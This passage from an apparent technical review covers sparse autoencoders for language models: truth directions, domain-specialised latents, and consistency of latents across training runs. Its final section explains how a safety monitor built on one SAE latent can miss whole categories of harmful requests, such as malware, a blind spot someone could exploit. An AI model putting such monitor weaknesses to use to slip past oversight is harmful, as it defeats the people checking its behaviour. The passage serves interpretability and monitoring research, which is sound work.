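Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so directions in which the activations barely vary have little effect on the similarity. For example, suppose the first coordinate has variance 100 and the second, independent of it, has variance 0.01. The ordinary cosine similarity of u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3) is −0.8, but the Mahalanobis version is 0.998.

This measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer between domains, whereas ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 per cent. The close fit is partly to be expected, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and a probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe will generally also do well. But the result shows that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two truth directions are really different.

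Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found correctness directions by averaging the difference between correct and incorrect answers to fifty questions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for school science and for biology had a cosine similarity below 0.16. Even so, using the science direction to choose answers to the biology questions improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points over choosing the model's most probable answer. On questions about common misconceptions, the science direction added only about 5 points, compared with about 42 for a direction found on those questions.

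### Separating general and specialised directions

Ying and colleagues looked for both types of direction by removing information step by step. They trained a probe on all domains, then removed its direction from every activation. For a direction v of length one, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

They trained another probe on what remained and repeated the process. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, each worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on statements from a simulated insider-trading case. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on single domains. Most of the remaining directions did well in their own domain but were near chance elsewhere.

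Another method, LEACE, erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked on their own domains, but they stopped transferring to some of the domains they had worked on before. A model of overlapping subspaces fitted to these results assigned most of the capacity to directions shared by three to six domains.

Five perpendicular directions that all work across domains are hard to reconcile with one general truth direction. A general subspace would fit better, which matches the view that the stable unit has several dimensions. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) supports this view with interventions that used cones containing many directions and reliably reversed models' responses to factual statements.

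A direction that predicts truth may not affect how the model answers. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by adding directions to the model's activations and measuring the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong one. On average, the specialised directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05, which raises the ratio by about 5 per cent. The general directions lowered the logarithm by 0.07, which lowers the ratio by about 7 per cent. These effects are small, and the questions were all factual, which favours directions found on factual statements. The general directions also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more.

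Training can also make a domain more separate. Probes for definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before Llama-3.3-70B was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. The statements had not become harder, so the increase in specialisation came from changes to the model's weights.

### From truth probes to latents

None of these studies compared dictionaries of different sizes, so none provides evidence of feature splitting. A probe can use any direction, including a sum of many latents' directions, so we can't infer from how well it transfers whether an SAE will have a single latent for truth or several specialised ones. A commenter on *Truth is Universal* similarly asked whether the general truth direction is an elementary feature or a combination of others.

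Unlike a probe, an SAE has to account for most of the variance in the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth direction captured 17 per cent of the variance for simple city facts, 3 per cent for two-city lists and about 1 per cent for the longer lists, so a truth latent would do little to improve an SAE's reconstruction of the longer lists. The direction for one-step arithmetic also captured only about 1 per cent, but a probe still separated true equations from false ones well. The lack of a truth latent therefore wouldn't show that the information was missing.

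Truth probes could help explain why a latent becomes inactive. Suppose an SAE latent is active on true statements about one city but inactive on true statements about five. If a probe trained on the one-city statements still works on the five-city statements, absorption is a likely cause. If only a probe trained on the five-city statements works, the model may have a specialised direction for them. If neither probe works, changing the dictionary size would not restore the signal at that layer.

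## Do more varied inputs produce more specialised features?

Variety in the training text can affect an SAE's latents in two ways. The language model's training text determines which features the model has, and the SAE's training text determines which of those features are common enough to get a latent. Most of the evidence concerns the SAE's text, since training several SAEs on one model usually takes far less compute than training several models.

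### A fixed dictionary favours common concepts

A new latent lowers the average reconstruction error by roughly

saving = p × e

where p is the share of tokens on which its concept occurs and e is how much the latent reduces the squared error on each of them. Suppose a latent for the word "often" saves 2 units on one token in 2,000, and a latent for glandular fever saves 20 units on one token in 10 million. The first saves 0.001 units per token on average and the second only 0.000002, so a dictionary with room for one of them should learn "often". In medical text where glandular fever comes up once in 10,000 tokens, its latent would save 0.002 units and would win.

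The latents of a fixed-size dictionary should therefore be more general when the training text is more varied, and more specialised when it is narrower. A dictionary that grows with the variety of its text could have both general and specialised latents.

Templeton and colleagues measured how rare a concept can be and still have its own latent. They looked for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. They then counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. In all three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was close to one divided by the number of working latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would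 need about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

That last figure extends the rule about 80-fold beyond the largest dictionary the researchers trained. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Claude's, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' text or in Claude's mattered. If a model barely learned a concept because it was rare in the model's training text, changing the SAE's text wouldn't help.

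### Dictionaries trained on one subject

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using only medical text (about 195,000 questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens). At every level of sparsity, these SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance in the activations than Gemma Scope SAEs, whose training text covered many subjects.

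The medical SAEs also left smaller errors than broad SAEs, and a linear formula could predict less of that error from the activations. Such a formula can predict much of a broad SAE's error, which suggests that the dictionary lacks directions for features the model represents linearly.

The researchers' examples fit the budget argument. The medical dictionary had latents for infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever), fractures of the femur, and hair cells in the ear. In the same kind of text, Gemma Scope latents responded to "often", to forms of "get", and to the articles "a" and "an". But the medical examples also included a latent for negation, and the Gemma Scope examples included one for medical images.

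Examples from medical text can't show whether these latents are also active on other subjects. One medical latent responded to "prolapse" in descriptions of both heart valves and the uterus. The researchers labelled it "lapse", and it might respond just as strongly to text about a lapsed insurance policy.

The medical text was also narrow in format. About 94 per cent of the examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and the researchers gave every example the same layout. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the format of the questions rather than their medical content. An SAE trained on law questions in the same layout would help to separate these effects.

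O'Neill and colleagues expected narrow training to reduce splitting and absorption. It could instead increase splitting, because once every common medical concept has a latent, spare latents can divide those concepts further. Their largest dictionary had about a million latents and was trained on 49 million tokens. Better reconstruction doesn't show which effect was stronger, because splitting also improves reconstruction.

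### Adding latents for what a dictionary misses

Another approach keeps the general SAE and trains a small second one to predict its errors. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) gave the second SAE 1,024 latents and allowed about five to be active per token. Its input is the original activation x, and its target is the error x − x̂, where x̂ is the general SAE's reconstruction. Adding its output to x̂ gives the combined reconstruction.

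They trained a separate second SAE for each of three domains. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B were:

| Text | Variance explained by general SAE | With second SAE | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 47, then 52 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 57, then 62 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 56, then 61 |
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.717 to 0.719 | 50, then 50 or 51 |

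The last column gives better evidence of specialisation than the medical examples do. Each second SAE added about five active latents per token in its own domain but at most one on general web text, as we would expect if its latents were specialised. The first SAE's latents didn't change, so the new ones didn't come from splitting them.

The researchers also fine-tuned the whole general SAE on the debates. The variance it explained rose to 0.850 on the debates but fell from 0.719 to 0.515 on general text, which directly shows the competition for latents. Adding 1,024 latents to the general dictionary and training only those worked about as well as the second SAE, explaining 0.774 of the variance on the debates with slightly more active latents. The gain seems to come mainly from having extra latents for the domain, whether or not they learn from errors.

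However, a latent trained on errors may not match a feature of the model. Suppose the general SAE reconstructs a mention of benzene with a latent for chemicals. The second SAE then only has to add the difference between benzene and chemicals in general, and its latent may point along that difference. The large improvement on Russian is also weak evidence that the new latents specialise by subject, because they could respond to the language or its alphabet.

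### Rare concepts and varied samples

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned a general SAE on text chosen for its subject. They started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and searched a large web collection for similar passages, which gave them 13.9 million tokens. They then listed the ten tokens that each latent promoted most. This SAE's lists covered more of the rare words in physics papers than the lists from an SAE fine-tuned on the whole collection.

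They also tested whether the extra latents were useful. A classifier trained to tell professors from nurses had seen only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers removed latents that carried gender information, then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of sex and profession had the lowest accuracy. This was 76.0 per cent with general SAEs and 88.5 per cent with specialised ones. After they retrained the classifier, the gap almost disappeared (89.0 against 89.5 per cent).

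The benefit was larger when fewer latents were available. With an eighth of each dictionary, accuracy before retraining was 48.6 per cent for the general SAEs and 78.8 per cent for the specialised ones. We would expect this if general SAEs use most of a small dictionary for concepts that the task doesn't need.

Changing the loss can also help rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss with

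tilted loss = (1/t) × ln(average of eᵗᴸ)

where L is the loss on one example and t controls how much the worst examples count. If 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, the ordinary average is 1.09. The tilted loss is about 5.4 at t = 1 and approaches 10 as t grows. In a 64-latent SAE for a tiny model of children's stories, a very large t produced some latents that were narrower than usual and others that were broader. Giving rare cases more weight therefore doesn't simply replace general latents with specialists.

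Variety can also mean choosing activations that differ from one another, whatever their subject. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with random sampling across three language models and four SAE designs, using equal amounts of data. The diversity method repeatedly picked the activation farthest from those already chosen. In 79 per cent of comparisons, it produced latents that a language model could describe more accurately. Random sampling gave better reconstructions, and neither method consistently reduced absorption. But the diversity method tended to pick activations of unusually large magnitude, so these results may not hold for data that covers a wider range of subjects.

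Choosing the SAE's training text has limits. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) warns that SAEs trained on text unlike the model's own training data often capture quirks of the dataset, and proposes training them on text the model generates instead.

### How specialised structure forms during pretraining

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict ordinary text. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed this process in three models with about a billion parameters each. They trained crosscoders, which can share one dictionary between several saved copies of a model. For each latent, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, then compared this effect across the copies.

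In Pythia-1B, the latents that mattered after 1 billion tokens of training often responded to particular words or fragments, such as "woman" or the "-ans" in "vans". After 4 billion tokens, one important latent responded to plural nouns for people, including "students" and "bloggers". A latent for prepositions had 99 per cent of its effect in the final copy of the model, after 286 billion tokens.

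BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, changed in a similar way. Early in training, it had a latent for main verbs in English only. Later checkpoints shared more of their important latents between languages, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet, though the overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly before it rose. Hindi shared fewer latents with the other languages, and most of the shared ones responded to punctuation or brackets.

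In this part of grammar, specialised latents gave way to more general ones as training went on. The researchers didn't examine whether latents became more specialised by subject, so the result doesn't rule that out. They also selected the most important latents and interpreted them by hand, using the examples that activated each one most strongly.

Finished models do show specialisation by kind of task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning). In six models, they found the 0.1 per cent of neurons that contributed most to each task. On average, two tasks shared about 23 per cent of these neurons within a domain and 6 per cent across domains (12.9 and 3.0 per cent when the number of neurons in both sets is divided by the number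 in either). Disrupting one task's neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. A model that performed poorly on the tasks didn't show the same pattern of overlap.

To study how tasks come to use different neurons, Li and Li (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter model from scratch in *Pre-carved Niches* and measured the overlap between tasks' top neurons at every step. Two tasks tested whether a noun agreed with the word before it, as in "this cat" and "these cats", one using regular nouns and the other irregular nouns. Before training began, these tasks already shared 15 per cent of their top neurons, against 1 per cent expected by chance. A version with an adjective before the noun had an overlap of only about 3 per cent with either task.

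A network with random weights can't have learned to specialise, so the initial overlap must come from the similarity of the sentences and the design of the network. During training, the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks rose in two jumps and passed 50 per cent after about 80 steps, or 168 million tokens. Physical reasoning tasks, which the model had barely begun to learn, showed no lasting increase in overlap. Li and Li suggest that a domain separates only once the model starts to learn it.

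This conclusion is tentative because it rests on two training runs of one small model. The rise in overlap came from a single grammatical construction, and the researchers plan to test whether physical reasoning separates in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. More importantly, none of these three studies compared models pretrained on broad text with models pretrained on narrow text. Bayazit's and Li's teams varied how much training a model had received, and longer training also gives a model more chances to learn from every subject.

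### Subject or notation

The effect of adding one adjective shows how much the form of a text can matter. Mathematical texts, unlike legal ones, usually contain symbols, so a latent that responds to equals signs could appear to specialise in mathematics. If it were active only on the mathematics in a sample, its entropy over domains would be zero, which is the score for a perfectly specialised latent.

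Researchers can separate subject from notation by writing each subject in both forms:

| Text | Latent for mathematics | Latent for symbols | Latent for mathematical symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in symbols | Active | Active | Active |
| Mathematics in words | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Chemistry in symbols | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Chemistry in words | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

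*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small study on the forum LessWrong, used 241 sets of matched texts, most of which expressed one idea in three forms, such as symbols, words and prose. It used existing SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B to find which specialised latents the forms shared. The average overlap between forms of the same topic was only 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma, where 1 would mean identical sets. About a third of the 19 pairs of forms shared no specialised latents.

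The author concluded that specialised latents mainly detect form. But an overlap of 0.15 is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between different topics. Han and colleagues measured overlap in the same way and took 12.9 per cent as evidence of shared structure, because the overlap across domains was only 3.0 per cent. Their neurons aren't directly comparable with these latents, but their result shows why a baseline matters. Some of the "forms" were also translations into French, German and Spanish, and different latents would be expected for different languages.

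Across all the latents, not only the specialists, activity was more similar between texts on the same topic than between texts on different topics. The average cosine similarity was 0.50 for the same topic and 0.14 for different topics in GPT-2, and 0.83 and 0.70 in Gemma. The models may therefore represent a topic through many latents that are each too general to count as specialists, which a search restricted to specialists would miss.

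Some specialised latents respond to more than notation. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to functions in code that add numbers. It was active on a function named "bar" when that function called another that added, but not when it called one that multiplied. The two programs looked almost the same, so the latent was evidently responding to what the function did. Forcing it to be active made the model treat a multiplication as an addition and answer 3 instead of 2 for 1 times 2.

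### Reasoning in several languages

Translating a problem is another way to change its form while keeping its content. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) collected written reasoning from four models in ten languages, on school-level questions and harder problems from the AIME competition. They looked for patterns that predicted correct answers and labelled each one general or task-specific.

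All eight examples the researchers list for the school problems are general, such as mixing languages or repeating a phrase. Three of the five for the AIME are task-specific, including the use of logarithm rules in German. This might suggest that harder and more varied mathematics calls for more specialised reasoning, but the researchers selected the examples that overlapped least between languages, so the proportions may not be typical. The two sets of problems also differ in the mathematics they cover and in the length of the models' answers, which averaged 275 steps for the AIME and 19 for the school problems.

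Ki and colleagues trained their SAEs on text embeddings from LaBSE, a separate model that gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. The latents therefore describe what the reasoning models wrote and can't show which features those models used. They also trained a separate SAE for each language, so they could compare descriptions of latents across languages but couldn't check whether one latent was active in all of them.

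Even the labels are hard to apply consistently. "Iterative reasoning and re-evaluation of previous steps" counts as task-specific in English, but repeated corrections to earlier steps count as general in Bengali. Both habits would be useful well beyond the AIME. Of the three task-specific examples, only the one about logarithms is about a specific mathematical topic.

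## Do separate training runs find the same features?

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If a researcher trains two SAEs on the same activations and changes only the seed, any difference between their latents comes from the training method, since the language model and the text are the same. A new seed can't reveal anything new about the model, though a larger dictionary or different text might. So if the latents change with the seed, a list of them partly reflects the method.

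### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no fixed order, so the twelfth latent in one run need not correspond to the twelfth in another. The simplest way to match them is to pair each latent with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, as O'Neill and colleagues did across dictionary sizes, though several latents can then share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent its own partner, choosing the pairs that maximise total similarity.

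Suppose latent A in one run has a similarity of 0.9 with latent C in the other run and 0.3 with latent D, while latent B has 0.8 with C and 0.4 with D. The simple method pairs both A and B with C, for an average similarity of 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs A with C and B with D, for an average of 0.65. The choice of method makes little difference in real dictionaries, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

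Researchers then report either the share of latents whose match reaches a cutoff, usually 0.7, or the average similarity of all the one-to-one pairs:

consistency = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ · bᵢ|

Here n is the number of latents, aᵢ is a latent's direction in one run, and bᵢ is its partner's direction in the other, both of length one. The two scores can differ considerably. If half the latents match perfectly and the other half match at 0.6, the average is 0.80, but only 50 per cent of the latents reach the cutoff. Chance contributes little to either score, because in 768 dimensions the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones is only about 0.15.

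### How much two runs have in common

In that paper, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder row and decoder column both matched the same latent in the other run, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was the 30 per cent mentioned earlier. A blog post on the seed experiments from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gives about 53 per cent.

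The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the latent it was paired with in another run was only 0.10.

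Larger dictionaries, which split features more finely, overlapped less between training runs. Overlap also fell when more latents were active per token. Paulo and Belrose took this as a sign that absorption isn't the main cause of the differences between runs, because absorption becomes rarer as more latents are active. Longer training increased the overlap.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that SAEs can be much more consistent than this and that researchers should routinely measure their consistency. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, and two TopK runs had an average similarity of 0.80. They tried several settings for each SAE design and kept the most consistent, so 0.80 is closer to the best result than to a typical one. The 42 per cent comes from a different score and a dictionary twice as large, so the two results don't contradict each other.

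Common latents were the most consistent across runs. Those active more than 26,700 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for those active fewer than 2.4 times. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated how alike the descriptions of two matched latents were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the pairs with the most similar directions averaged 8.3, compared with 1.7 for the least similar.

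Song and colleagues also used artificial data, in which they knew the true features:

| Latents in the SAE | True features | Similarity to true features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About the same |
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 latents for 80 features, each run recovered the true features well but used its spare latents differently. Two runs can therefore disagree even when both have found all the true features. With too few latents, runs disagree partly because neither can represent every feature. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a score of 0.80 could result from having too many latents or too few.

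A theorem explains why the matched case works. If every activation is an exact combination of k latents, and no two such combinations give the same vector, then a large enough set of examples fixes the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its latents. The theorem uses this many examples:

examples = k × C(n, k)²

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. The theorem's guarantee needs about 941,000 examples for 16 latents with 3 active. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number of examples needed has more than 360 digits. Fewer can be enough in practice, since the first experiment in the table used only 50,000. But the theorem can't guarantee that SAEs trained on a language model will agree, because they would need far too many examples and they never reconstruct the activations exactly.

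### Latents that reappear in nearly every run

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably each latent reappears across training runs, which an average for the whole dictionary doesn't show. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

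On average, two of these SAEs shared about three-quarters of their latents by this measure. The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of the latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. The unstable share fell with longer training, but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

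Unstable latents usually responded to the surface form of text, such as words that start with "Tor" or contain "cran". Stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "no longer" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4 per cent of unstable latents and 32 per cent of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable latents with 88 per cent accuracy.

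Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by removing a number of stable ones and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent, so the unstable group accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The researchers concluded that stable latents carry most of the information relevant to both. Part of the difference may arise because stable latents more often activate strongly.

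A dictionary can also consist almost entirely of stable latents. The researchers pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. However, some of its latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

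In a control experiment, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had a much smaller share of stable latents, although many latents still received descriptions that scored well in automatic tests. Stability is therefore better evidence than a plausible description that a latent reflects something the language model learned.

### Which SAE designs agree most

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several sparse autoencoder designs on the same layer of GPT-2. These included JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned activation threshold, and HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, the number of latents active per token.

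| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable but gave the worst reconstructions. Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 SAEs agreed more across training runs than TopK SAEs did. This helps to explain why Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94 per cent of latents in their GPT-2 SAEs, which had an L1 penalty and relatively small dictionaries.

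Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK more consistent than L1. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) points out this conflict and mentions dead latents as a possible cause. Song and colleagues averaged over the whole dictionary, and their L1 SAEs had many latents that were hardly ever active. For example, if 80 per cent of latents work and match at 0.95, while the other 20 per cent are dead and match at 0.15, the average is only 0.79.

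The studies agree more closely on the effect of k. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m and found that 64 per cent of latents were stable at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and 3 per cent at k = 256. Most latents were dead at k = 256, but even among the live ones only about 16 per cent were stable.

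This alone is not a good enough reason to choose a low k, because two runs could learn the same mixed features, like those Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 was too low.

### The same plane with different axes

Two runs can also learn different latents that describe the same thing. Suppose some activations spread evenly over a plane and, for simplicity, latents can take negative values. One run learns latents with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The other learns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are the same axes rotated by 45 degrees. Each latent's best match in the other run has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, although both pairs can reconstruct every point in the plane.

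This example just passes the usual cutoff of 0.7, so it would count as full agreement. With a third dimension, the result can be the reverse. If one run uses the ordinary axes, another could use

(2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

These directions are also at right angles to one another, but every best match scores only 0.67. The runs would share no latents by the 0.7 rule, even though they cover the same space.

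Sparsity usually removes this freedom to choose axes. If the plane contains two features that rarely occur together, a token with one of them takes one active latent to describe when the axes lie along the features, and two when the axes are rotated. Sparsity doesn't settle the choice when no set of axes gives a clearly sparser description, which can happen when many features share a few dimensions.

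Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether separate runs find the same features, using artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run and closely matched the true features. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found similar subspaces for them. Block-sparse featurizers treat such a plane as one unit, so they don't have to choose axes within it.

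### Noise, rotated axes or a partial list

In GPT-2, unstable latents occupied the same part of the space in every run, which there would be no reason to expect if they were only noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for the original ones. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked nearly as well on another.

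However, the shared region is large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents filled 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (roughly 450 to 500), compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. Even a random 475-dimensional subspace would contain about 62 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction. The result is good evidence that the unstable latents aren't pure noise, but it doesn't show that they are rotated axes in a few small subspaces. The researchers say that rotation may not explain every unstable latent.

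The model could instead have a definite feature for each of these patterns, but too many for one dictionary, so each run would learn a different selection. An SAE in the main experiment had about 1,600 unstable latents. If each run learned a random sample of that size from a larger set of equally common features, a reappearance rate of 5 per cent would mean the set contained about 32,000 features. Features for parts of words could easily share a region of the space, so the subspace result fits this explanation too.

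The 96 dictionaries could help to separate the two possibilities. If the unstable directions in each run are drawn from a fixed set, the same ones should occasionally recur almost exactly. If the axes are instead particular to each run, the directions should be spread more evenly through the shared region, with few such repeats.

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours were more stable, which the rotated-axes explanation doesn't predict. They had expected these latents to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to place the axes. Matched latents were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. A stable latent's match therefore seems to be the same latent rather than another direction from the same subspace. But this test covered only stable latents, so it doesn't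 show what the unstable ones are.

Splitting tends to produce latents with close neighbours, so this finding suggests that at least some narrow latents are reproducible. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond SAEs*. They replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best sparse combination for each activation, and added a penalty for active latents with very similar directions. Across four vision and language models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84, about 18 per cent higher than the average for six SAE designs. It was only 2 per cent higher than the best of the six, although the latents' activity also became more consistent.

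The new method found narrower latents that recurred across runs. In Pythia-160M, an ordinary SAE had one latent for baseball, whereas the new method had separate latents for team names, pitching and field positions. Enlarging the dictionary produced further splits. Some of the disagreement between runs therefore comes from the SAE's encoder and isn't an unavoidable result of finer detail.

The evidence best supports the view that SAEs find a real but incomplete set of features. In the GPT-2 experiment, about half the latents recurred in nearly every run, depended on what the model had learned, and accounted for most of the reconstruction. The rest probably include both latents that divide the same space along different directions in each run and latents for real features that only some runs pick from a larger set. Nobody has measured the proportions.

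### What agreement can't establish

Agreement between training runs is more informative when the runs start from very different points. Brzozowski and Chung examined archetypal SAEs, which build each latent's direction from averages of real activations. These had seemed unusually stable, but the runs had all started with the same decoder directions. When they gave ordinary TopK SAEs that same shared start, those were more consistent across runs than the archetypal ones. With separate random starts, archetypal runs converged more slowly than ordinary ones.

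Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used random initialisations but trained every SAE on the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes latents easier to match, so latents may be less stable when the order also changes.

Two SAEs can also have similar reconstruction quality but learn different latents. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, but only 17 per cent of latents met the strict standard that Paulo and Belrose used. At 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

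Even latents with matching directions may have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two vision models by removing a latent and, separately, its match from another run. A pair passed, meaning the two removals counted as equivalent, if the difference between their effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Many of the pairs that failed were poorly matched, but in the worst setting only 304 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 passed. No similar figure exists for the language-model SAEs in the seed studies above.

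Agreement between runs also does not prove that the model uses a latent, because both runs have the same training objective and could learn the same merged latents, as in the punctuation example. Choi and colleagues found that agreement between runs correlated closely with recovery of the true features in artificial data (0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activity). But their artificial features occurred independently of one another, so the data contained none of the parent and child features that lead SAEs to learn the same wrong latents.

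## What splitting means for monitoring, steering and circuit analysis

Most practical uses of an SAE don't need a unique list of the model's features. A safety monitor, for example, only has to detect harmful requests. It doesn't matter how many latents it uses, or whether another training run would have found the same ones. A stable set matters more to someone who wants to count a model's features, or to conclude that the model lacks a feature because no latent matches it.

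| Use | Needs a stable set of features? | What splitting can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept | No | A single latent misses whole categories of cases |
| Steering the model | No | Changing one latent changes part of a concept |
| Explaining one output | No | One cause appears as several |
| Comparing explanations across prompts | Yes, or stable groups | A shared cause looks like different causes |
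| Suggesting hypotheses | No | More of the suggestions are narrow |
| Listing everything a model represents | Yes | The list changes with the dictionary |

### Why one latent makes a poor detector

Suppose an engineer monitors a chatbot with a latent that seems to respond to all harmful requests. The SAE also has a narrower latent for malware, which has absorbed the general one on requests to write malicious software, so the general latent does not fire on them. The monitor therefore misses every malware request, and anyone who discovered this gap could exploit it every time. If a fifth of harmful requests are about malware, the monitor still catches the other 80 per cent, such as those about fraud or weapons, so its overall detection rate may look acceptable.

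The engineer could easily overlook this, because people usually interpret a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly, and those would all be harmful requests. Chanin and colleagues point out that even the more rigorous studies have mostly measured precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct. A monitor also needs high recall, meaning it catches most of the cases it should. The F1 score can be fairly high even when recall is low. A latent with perfect precision and an F1 score of 0.81, the score of the S latent that missed "short", would miss about a third of its cases.

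Several latents together can fill the gap, because the narrower latent still carries the direction of the general concept. A detector can add up the latents' contributions along that direction:

score = Σ zᵢ (dᵢ · w)

Here zᵢ is a latent's value, dᵢ is its direction, and w is the unit vector in the direction of the general concept. In the earlier example with one child feature, the punctuation latent gives a score of 1 on a full stop. On a comma it is inactive, but the merged latent has a value of 1.41 and an overlap of 0.71 with the punctuation direction, so the score is again 1. The "short" latent makes up for the inactive S latent in the same way.

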